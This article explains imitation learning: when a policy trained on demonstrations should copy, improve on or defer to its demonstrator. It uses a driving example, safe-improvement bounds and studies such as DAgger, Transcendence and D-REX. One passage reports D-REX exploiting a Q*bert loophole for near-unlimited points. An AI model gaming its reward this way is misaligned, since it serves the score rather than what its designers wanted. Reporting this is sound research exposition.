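# When an AI trained from demonstrations should refuse to improve on its demonstrator

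## The choice between copying, improving and asking

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of someone else exercising it. Engineers use it for cars, robots and language models. Most of the literature calls the person or system being recorded the "expert", but "demonstrator" is more neutral because it leaves open how good the recorded behaviour is. The records usually contain habits with no evident purpose. A program can keep such a habit, drop it where another action seems to score better, or ask a person to decide. Here, refusing to improve means declining to depart from established behaviour, which is unrelated to a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request.

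Suppose a driving model learned from recordings of one careful driver's commutes. At a certain junction the driver always slows to walking pace, although the camera shows an empty road every time. Slowing adds about two seconds to the trip, so if the model is also scored on trip time, it will tend to keep its speed there. Whether it should depends on why the driver slows, which the recordings don't show. The driver may have a habit left over from years when the road was busier, or there may be a driveway hidden from the camera by a hedge, from which a child on a bicycle emerges a few times a year.

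### States, actions and values

The standard vocabulary appears in Santana (2025), *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the traffic around it. An *action* is what the agent does there. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so "at this junction, slow with probability 0.9" is a piece of a policy. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that stands for how desirable the step was. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

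G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The *horizon* is the number of steps in a run. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy. Because value averages the returns of all possible runs, a single run can still end in a crash even when the policy has a high value.

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to copy. It uses no reward, and trains a model on recorded pairs of a state and the demonstrator's action in it until the model predicts those actions well. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, imitation methods are usually designed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, though some try to outperform the expert.

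*Offline reinforcement learning* also works from a fixed set of records, without trying actions in the world, but it uses rewards to search for a policy that earns more. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) showed that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can beat cloning on expert data, especially in tasks with a long horizon. Its limit is *coverage*, meaning how well the records include the states the new policy would meet and the actions it would choose. The commuter never kept speed at the junction, so the records contain nothing about what happens to a car that does.

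One more definition is needed to express how far a new policy has moved from the old one. The *KL divergence* of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the sum, over all actions, of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)). Here Q is the *reference policy*, the model of trusted behaviour. Suppose a less consistent driver slows on 90% of passes and keeps speed on 10%, and a new policy does each half the time. Then

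0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

The divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm; with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.74 bits. Exchanging P and Q changes the result to 0.368 nats. For the driver who *always* slows, Q gives zero probability to keeping speed, so the divergence is infinite for any policy that ever keeps speed. Any finite limit on this divergence would therefore forbid keeping speed.

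### Four meanings of "no worse than the demonstrator"

One might naturally require an improved policy to be no worse than the demonstrator, whose behaviour then serves as the *baseline policy*. "No worse" has at least four meanings, and a policy can satisfy one while violating another.

Suppose nine junctions in ten are open and one in ten has a hedge that hides a driveway. Slowing down adds two seconds of delay at either kind. Keeping speed adds no delay at an open junction, but at a hedged one it leads to a collision once in 1,000 passes. If a collision counts as 10,000 seconds of delay, keeping speed past a hedge adds an average of 10 seconds.

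| Junction | Share of passes | Driver (always slows) | Model (keeps speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | −2 | 0 |
| Hedged | 10% | −2 | −10 |
| Average | | −2 | −1 |

The model is better than the driver on average, losing a mean of one second against the driver's two, but it is worse by eight seconds at each hedged junction. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines a policy improvement more strictly, as a new policy whose value is at least as high as the baseline's in every state.

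Updating a language model can also raise its average accuracy while making some individual answers worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) deals with "negative flips", questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. If the old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the new one loses four of those but gains twelve others, accuracy rises to 88%. The negative flip rate is 5% (4 of 80), and a user who relied on those four answers is worse off.

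Both meanings so far assume that the true values are known. In practice they can only be estimated from records, so a third meaning is improvement *with high probability*. The usual guarantee, called safe policy improvement, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's. Nadjahi and colleagues start by requiring this bound to hold in every environment statistically compatible with the records. The hedge example shows why such a guarantee is needed. Even if the records did contain 50 passes at full speed, the chance that none of them ended in a collision would be 0.999^50, or about 95%, so nearly every dataset of that size would make the hedge look harmless.

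The probability 1 − δ refers to randomness in data collection and training, not to individual trips. If δ is 0.05 and twenty teams each gather their own records and apply the same method, one team on average may end up with a policy that breaks the margin. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies this idea with a method that proposes a change only where it can certify a gain and otherwise abstains, leaving the baseline in place. Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method kept its error rate at or below 5%.

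One theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues bounds the possible loss in every state with probability 1 − δ. It applies only to policies that look at least as good as the baseline in each state of the estimated model and stay close to the baseline where data are thin. They concede that these conditions lead to conservative solutions.

The fourth meaning is that the policy *never causes a listed bad event*. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a formal version, which requires the accumulated safety cost of a run to stay below a threshold with probability 1. If each collision has a cost and the threshold is zero, no run may contain a collision. Even improvement in every state does not guarantee this. If the chance of a collision at the hedge falls to one in 10,000 passes, keeping speed there has an average cost of one second, compared with the driver's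 two. The model is then better at every junction but still occasionally hits a cyclist. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own guarantee, which limits a policy's expected cost but not the cost of any single run.

Nobody can guarantee with probability 1 that an event won't happen on a public road. In practice, the fourth standard rules out accepting a higher risk of certain events to save seconds. Unlike the other three standards, it does not compare the AI with the demonstrator. A demonstrator who sometimes causes the listed event also fails the standard, and so does a faithful copy of that demonstrator.

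An AI can perform well on average and still fail in particular situations, as Waymo's robotaxis have. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Those drivers are a benchmark rather than demonstrators in the strict sense, but this is still a comparison of average performance. During the 2025/2026 school year, however, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had passed school buses stopped for children, which is against state law.

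### What a wrong choice costs

The US National Transportation Safety Board described one of these incidents in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but no crash followed.

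If the car had copied the traffic around it, it would have broken the law at once. Its own first action was correct, but it then asked a human, and the answer led it to do the wrong thing. Asking is only as safe as the answer, although it is often treated as the safe option.

Copying goes wrong when the demonstrators' practice is bad. In 2023 InsideEVs reported on a demonstration drive of version 12 of Tesla's driving software. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Elon Musk said Tesla had to train the system specially to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The car still rolled over the line at one intersection during the drive. A program that only copied human drivers would have learned to slow down at stop signs without stopping, and a fleet would have repeated the habit at every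 junction with a stop sign.

Staying close to the demonstrations is cautious only if the demonstrator acted sensibly, so copying does more harm where people perform badly under pressure. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) concerns cars whose rear wheels have begun to slide. Few drivers react well to that, so good demonstrations are almost impossible to collect. Some training methods combine a reward for the task with a term for resemblance to the demonstrations. The paper's analysis finds that this term pulls the policy towards the human's clumsy correction even in states where a better action exists.

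Improving goes wrong in the opposite way, because its gains tend to be small, frequent and visible, while its losses tend to be rare, large and late. In the junction example, slowing has a penalty of 2 and a collision has a penalty of 10,000, so keeping speed is better only if the chance of a collision is below one in 5,000. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 collision-free passes without slowing, and the commuter's records contain no passes of that kind. Because the penalty for slowing is so small, copying the habit is the better choice until someone finds out more. The skid is different because the copied action may itself end in a crash.

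Handing the decision over, or *deferral*, takes time and attention even when the answer is right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days, when the fleet was smaller. It responded to the outage by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

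The weakness there was that every car met the same unusual condition at the same time. Asking once about a standing rule takes much less time than asking at every light. If someone asks the commuter why the slowing is necessary and learns that it no longer is, the time saved over thirty passes makes up for a one-minute conversation.

### Copying an action and acting as the demonstrator would

Suppose roadworks appear at the junction, with one lane closed and a temporary traffic light showing red. The recorded action is to slow to walking pace and carry on, but the driver would stop here. A model that repeats the recorded action would therefore behave differently from one that does what the driver would do, though both could be described as copying.

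Behavioural cloning trains directly only on the recorded actions. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving-simulator experiment, starts from a mismatch between training and driving. Training reduces the error in states the expert visited, but when the model drives, its own small errors carry it into states the expert never demonstrated, where they can compound. A low error on held-out recordings is therefore necessary for good driving but not enough to show that the model drives well.

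To act as the demonstrator would in a new state, a model has to generalise, and knowing the purpose of the behaviour helps. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning *how* an expert acts from learning *why*. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the second by inferring a reward that would explain the behaviour and then looking for actions that serve it. If the reason for slowing is the hedge, the model should slow at other hedges too, and may stop slowing here once someone cuts this one down. But the model has to infer the reason from the same recordings that did not make it clear, and the true reason may be something they do not contain.

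So the instruction to keep to established behaviour is clear only where the records have enough examples. An *unfamiliar state* is one that is absent from the records or too rare in them to support an estimate, so it has no established behaviour to keep. The action that most resembles the recordings is then as much a guess as any other, and in the red light example it is wrong.

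## What copying alone does in familiar and unfamiliar states

A cloned model acts even in unfamiliar states, because a policy returns some action in every situation. We can explain where that action comes from by looking at what the training procedure measures and what it leaves unspecified.

### What the loss fits

The model being trained is typically a neural network, and a *loss* measures how badly it predicts the recordings. The usual choice is the logarithmic loss, which adds up one term for each recorded pair of a state s and an action a:

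L(π) = Σ ln(1/π(a|s)).

A term is close to zero if the model gave the demonstrator's action a probability near 1, and large if it gave that action a low probability. Training gradually changes the network's weights to reduce the sum. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models use the same loss to learn to predict the next piece of text.

The less consistent driver slows at the junction on 90% of passes. If the model gives slowing a probability p, its average loss there is 0.9 × ln(1/p) + 0.1 × ln(1/(1 − p)). This is 0.693 for p = 0.5, 0.325 for p = 0.9 and 0.470 for p = 0.99, with the minimum at exactly p = 0.9. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the model match how often the driver slows, and careless passes count as much as well-judged ones.

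Every term in the sum belongs to a recorded state. Suppose two models agree at every recorded junction, but one stops at the red light at the roadworks and the other drives on. Their losses are identical, so the loss provides no basis for choosing between them. A model's behavior at the roadworks depends on the network's structure, its starting weights and whatever features link the new scene to old ones. A network that learned about traffic lights from other data may well stop. A network that has only seen this commute may treat the scene as the usual junction with some clutter in it, and another thousand recordings of the same commute would not change that.

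### How small errors compound

Roadworks put the car in an unfamiliar state, but a model can also reach one through its own errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting total penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. To derive the bound, let a run have T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let the demonstrator always take the same action in the same state. Let e be the model's error rate per step, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits.

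1. Run the model and the demonstrator side by side from the same start, with the same chance events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs.
2. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps, which is eT.
3. After the first disagreement the model may be in states the demonstrator never visits, and e carries no information about those. In the worst case the model pays the full cost of 1 at every step, which adds at most T.

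The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T = eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, the maximum possible for the whole episode.

Such a loss can occur if a model always gets the first step wrong, even if it would get the other 99 right from the demonstrator's position. Its error rate on the recordings is only 1%, but it ruins every run. Evenly spread errors do less damage. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the model loses about 37 of 100 steps on average. At e = 0.001, it loses about 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

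The problem also occurs in tasks that don't involve vehicles. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous prediction, it makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, according to the example's formula.

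### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first round is ordinary cloning. Then the learner takes control, and the demonstrator says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reaches. The engineers add these labelled states to the dataset, retrain the learner on everything collected so far, and repeat the process. Finally, they keep the version that does best in validation.

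The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to a run's total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run in which the demonstrator controls all T steps. It then gives the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner controls the whole run. Each handover changes one decision, in a state that the learner reached. It raises the cost only if the learner and demonstrator disagree there, and by at most u. If e is now the error rate in the learner's *own* states, the T handovers add at most uTe to the total cost.

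If the demonstrator can always get back on course within about two steps, u is about 2, and the 1% learner loses at most two steps out of 100. The loss is then of order eT. If a single wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is close to T and the bound returns to eT², since DAgger can teach the learner to recover only when recovery is possible.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. Cloning a human player did not improve with more data. Most of the extra laps looked alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned player often ended up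 in that position and stayed stuck. Players trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but the demonstrator then labeled those positions and they learned to get out.

The drawback is that a half-trained model has to act, which is harmless in a video game but unacceptable near a hidden driveway. The demonstrator must also know what to do in situations that good driving avoids, such as a skid. If the learner chooses when to ask, the demonstrator has less to label but still needs this knowledge.

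### When the length of the task does not matter

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues replied that it is often too pessimistic. Suppose the learner picks from N candidate policies by minimising the logarithmic loss on n complete recorded runs, and let R be the range of possible total reward. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

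8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

T does not appear in this bound. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 14% of R, whether a run has 50 steps or 500. The older derivation limits the chance of any disagreement during a run to eT. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, and n complete recordings keep it to roughly ln(N)/n, however long the runs are. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than growth in proportion to T².

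The result requires that the candidates include the demonstrator's own policy. The model should also use the same parameters at every step, as almost all practical systems do; with separate parameters for each step, ln(N) itself grows with T. A demonstrator who acts partly at random is harder to copy, since the error then shrinks with the square root of n instead of n. Foster and colleagues prove that under these conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in every case. They also construct special cases in which asking the demonstrator helps a great deal, for example when the demonstrator's first move is too complicated to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct at the second.

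Foster and colleagues' experiments support the theory. Clones of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player fell no further behind their demonstrators as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. But in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the gap widened with length, which they attribute to the longer task needing a more complex policy.

In each experiment the demonstrator was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the candidate policies were certain to include the demonstrator's. A human driver's policy may not be among the candidates. If the commuter slows on hearing a bicycle bell, for example, no policy that uses only the camera image can reproduce that behaviour. When the demonstrator's policy is missing, the dependence on T can return under some measures of the mismatch. The guarantee also applies only to average reward in the environment where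 the recordings were made, so it doesn't cover roadworks that appeared afterwards.

### Steering wheels and robot arms

The derivations above treat a model's action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. That works for button presses and words but not for steering, where a model that turns the wheel 3.01 degrees instead of 3.00 would count as different at every step. For steering, the analysis needs to track whether such small differences fade or grow.

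Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors in copying a demonstrator can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a deviation of one millimetre grows by 10% per step, it reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Surprisingly, this can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and recordings from which the learner cannot tell which system it is in. The corrections that steady one system destabilise the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave better results than every learned policy.

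The theorem covers any method, including offline reinforcement learning, that learns from the demonstrations alone and produces a smooth policy with a fixed amount of randomness. Adding rewards to the same recordings therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but sufficiently varied demonstrations do, as do some more elaborate kinds of policy. The theorem describes worst cases, so it is consistent with Foster and colleagues' success in cloning the walking figure.

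Robot engineers already used one such policy, *action chunking*, in which the model takes one observation, predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that this prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable on their own. For other systems, they recommend adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include the demonstrator's corrections. In a simulated running task, this did as well as methods that consult the demonstrator repeatedly. The disturbances lead only to states near the demonstrator's usual path, and the demonstrator must be able to recover from them.

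It is less settled why chunking works so well in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, examined 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. People's actions were easier to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier than from the current one. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did as well as chunking on these tasks. Elsewhere, chunking had a further advantage. Lazzati and colleagues attribute it to chunking acting like several models whose errors partly cancel.

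Without such help, cloning a robot's actions one step at a time can fail almost completely. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain cloning succeeded in an average of 0.5% of attempts across 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five refinements reached 9.8%.

Current robot models still cope badly once something has gone wrong. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) reviews a competition in which teams had a robot flip and scan parcels. Soft parcels sometimes slipped or stopped halfway through a flip, in positions that the demonstrations rarely contained. The robot's next action was then less reliable and could make matters worse. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) found that after a failure, the average success rate of the models it tested fell from 35.5% to 4.0% on one group of tasks and from 26.2% to 0.3% on another. Models that also predict how the scene will change recovered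 more consistently.

A cautious policy that also collects the next round of data can make this gap permanent, because it avoids the states it would need to learn to recover from. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second policy purely to gather data. It seeks out uncertain states from which the main policy can still return to behaviour like the demonstrator's, and it controls 150 steps of a 500-step training run. After training, only the cautious policy acts. Chen and colleagues report better imitation and robustness for the same amount of practice. However, the method relies on a learned model of the world to predict which states are recoverable, and that model is least reliable in the uncertain states the second policy seeks out.

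### Averaging out the demonstrators' mistakes

A copy can outperform its demonstrators without any reward if their mistakes are scattered.

Suppose three demonstrators choose between two actions, and each is right in 70% of situations, independently of the others. A majority vote is right when all three are right, or exactly two:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the three demonstrators. With five such demonstrators, it would be right 83.7% of the time.

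A majority vote can't correct mistakes that all the demonstrators share. Suppose all three are wrong in the same 20% of situations, perhaps because they had the same instructor, and each is right 87.5% of the time in the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the vote is now right only 76.6% of the time. Adding more demonstrators who share these mistakes cannot raise that above 80%.

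The logarithmic loss fits a cloned model to the mixture of what all the demonstrators do, so the model's action probabilities already reflect their votes. If the model picks actions in proportion to those probabilities, it is in effect choosing a demonstrator at random each time, and is right 70% of the time. It follows the majority if it always picks the most probable action. Lowering a setting called *temperature* moves the model from the first way of acting towards the second, and near zero it almost always picks the most probable action. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that proportional choice cannot beat the best demonstrator when all of them contribute equally to the data. At a low enough temperature, the model can beat the best demonstrator, provided that the majority does.

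This also works with a single demonstrator whose slips are random. At low temperature, a clone of the driver who slows on 90% of passes would slow on all of them. That is an improvement if the other 10% were lapses of attention. But if the driver didn't slow on those passes because they could see that the driveway was clear, the clone has lost some of the driver's good judgement.

*Transcendence* tested the idea on chess. Its models learned to predict the next move from human games on the website Lichess, without being given the rules or who was winning. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around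 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives the first a rating nearer 1450. Either figure is more than 400 points above the rating of any player that model learned from.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its data lacked variety. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, stronger players' choices differed less from one another. They reason that random blunders may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players all lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them cannot supply it. This explanation fits the measurements, but they cover only three models.

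The gain also varied by position. Switching from proportional choice to the lowest temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the improvement came from avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say they have no evidence of the models finding solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

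### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A copy may also have knowledge that its demonstrator lacks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this case by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as an analogy for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The hope is that the strong model learns from the labels which task to do, then does it using its own abilities.

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor only if it disagrees with some of the supervisor's labels, so training it to reproduce every label prevents it from improving on the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 300 wrong. A student that reproduces every label is right on 700. A student that corrects 150 of the wrong labels but gets 30 of the others wrong is right on 820.

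*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. It also proves limits on the student's classification error that depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor and on the training objective. It recommends using a supervisor that performs well on new examples and is confident only when it is likely to be right, and not training the student for so long that it begins to fit the supervisor's errors.

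Stopping training early is most promising against errors that follow no pattern, because a capable model may quickly learn a consistent error, such as rolling through stop signs.

### What carries over to an unfamiliar state

A copy can keep the benefit of averaging in a state that is new only in its details. In chess, hardly any position in the training games repeats after about move 15, so the models must have combined moves from positions that were similar in the relevant ways. A junction with an unfamiliar parked car is probably also new only in its details. But the rules of chess never change during a game, and the theory in *Transcendence* assumes that test conditions match those in training.

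The roadworks do not meet that assumption. None of the recordings includes a red light, so they don't show what the demonstrators would do at one. The cloned model still has a most probable action, but it is only a guess. Lowering the temperature makes the model take that action more consistently without making it more likely to be right. Training several clones and letting them vote can cancel differences caused by their random starting weights, but not an error they all make because they learned from the same recordings. Even a unanimous vote to drive on is therefore weak evidence that driving on is safe.

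Practice at recovering from errors helps with the kinds of trouble that came up in training. A kart that has learned to steer back from the edge of the track should also manage it from a slightly different angle, and a car trained with small disturbances should correct a small drift. But this training doesn't teach either of them how to respond to temporary traffic lights.

Only knowledge from outside the demonstrations could help there. A model that has read the highway code or watched other cities' traffic may stop at the red light although its demonstrator never had to. Even then, a model may recognise something without knowing what to do with it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a robot that recognises a new cup may still not know how to grip it. The commute recordings cannot show whether the model has the knowledge it needs, so someone would have to test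 it at a red light.

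## Telling a demonstrator's mistake from a reason the learner cannot see

A model trained to copy a driver slows at the junction because the driver did. Deciding whether to drop the habit requires some idea of what the driver was trying to achieve. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the goal from demonstrations and then train a policy to achieve it better than the demonstrator did.

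### Inferring a goal by spoiling a copy

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a method called D-REX, which works in four steps.

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.25, it acts at random on a quarter of its steps and makes its own choice on the rest.
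3. Assume that a run with less noise is better than a run with more, and train a reward function to agree. If the function gives two runs totals of 3 and 1, it puts the chance that the first is better at e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. Training pushes these chances up for the less noisy runs.
4. Let a policy practise in the environment until it earns as much of the learned reward as it can.

The reward function rewards whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases. In a driving game, the car stays on the track less often with more noise, so the function rewards staying on the track. The colour of the sky is the same at every noise level, so it need not affect the reward. The policy can then stay on the track more reliably than the demonstrator did.

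Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were programs whose training the researchers had stopped early. Judging by the best of three training runs, D-REX beat the best single demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In Breakout, it averaged 94.7 points against a best demonstration of 59. It did worse in Pong, averaging −9.5 against a best demonstration of 14. In Q*bert, it scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. That is a huge improvement in score, but someone who wanted a program to play Q*bert well might not consider it an improvement.

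Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat its demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return must be larger than

2 × (largest reward error in any state)/(1 − γ),

plus a term for how far the learned policy's behaviour is from optimal. With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of up to 0.01 per state, the first part comes to 2, so the guarantee needs a demonstrator who falls more than 2 points short. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the inferred goal has to be before anyone can rely on it to do better.

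The method depends on the assumption that noise makes performance worse. Brown and colleagues checked this in their nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains. Even where it holds, it does little to distinguish a useful habit from a pointless one, because noise disrupts both. A noisy clone of the commuter would sometimes fail to slow at the junction, so slowing would be more common in the less noisy runs and would probably earn reward, whether or not the driver had a good reason for it.

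Other methods go beyond the demonstrator by rewarding novelty. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine imitation with a bonus for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, they report outscoring the demonstrator on Atari games and simulated robots, but acknowledge that curiosity-driven methods may pursue an objective that the demonstrations do not imply. Such a bonus would favour keeping speed at the junction simply because the commuter never did.

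### Robots that can move more freely than their demonstrators

Sometimes the reason for a demonstrator's poor performance is obvious. For example, a joystick may let a person move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, although the arm can move along all of them at once. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this case in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (presented at ICLR 2026).

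Their method ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns only how close each state is to the goal. A state k steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and the robot earns reward for moving to states with higher values. A shortcut passes through states that no demonstration visited, so the method estimates their values by interpolating between two states on the robot's own path whose values it can estimate with confidence. If one is 10 steps from the goal and the other is 2, a state halfway between them counts as 6 steps away. With δ = 0.9, it gets the value 0.9⁶, or 0.53.

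In a grid world where the demonstrator moved only along rows and columns but the robot could also move diagonally, only this method found the diagonal shortcut. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, a robot trained with this method reached the goal every time, while a clone of the demonstrator succeeded in 12% of attempts. On a real robot arm, the method cut the time to pick up an object from 100 seconds to 12.

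Li and colleagues assume that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and acts as well as the interface allows. Their method also needs a task with a clear final state. These conditions are reasonable for a joystick, but Li and colleagues mention that safety may also limit demonstrators to slow movements. If an operator moves the arm slowly because people work beside it, and the recordings do not show the people, the method will treat the slowness as a limitation to overcome.

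The commute also has a clear final state, arriving at work. A car that keeps its speed at the junction gets from one familiar stretch of road to the next in fewer steps, so this method would probably drop the habit that D-REX would keep. The two methods would treat the same recordings differently because they make different assumptions about why the demonstrator fell short.

### Why behaviour fits too many goals

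Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Many pairs fit the commuter:

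| What the driver wants | How the driver decides |
|---|---|
| A quick trip without hitting a hidden cyclist | Sensibly |
| A quick trip | Sensibly, apart from an old habit at this junction |
| To do exactly what the recordings show | By always taking the most wanted action |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine that ignores wants |
| The reverse of the first row | By always choosing what is worst for those wants |

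Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. This is true because, for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever reward it receives. More recordings cannot narrow down the reward function, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Not knowing how irrational a person is creates a worse ambiguity than those researchers already knew about. An observer cannot detect whether every reward has been doubled, but this does no harm because the best behaviour stays the same. If a person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can narrow down the other possibilities. That may not work when their degree of irrationality is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function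 that fits the observations.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by a short extra instruction, "apply p to R". So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The third and fourth rows of the table need only the policy and a few more instructions. They are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
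3. A realistic account of a person also has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. That takes additional information, so the realistic pair is more complex.
4. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The fifth row is therefore about as simple as the first.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily. But designing a language that favors the correct pair would require already knowing that pair.

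### What extra assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a person's goals requires what they call normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what the person wants or how they plan, and observation alone cannot establish them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

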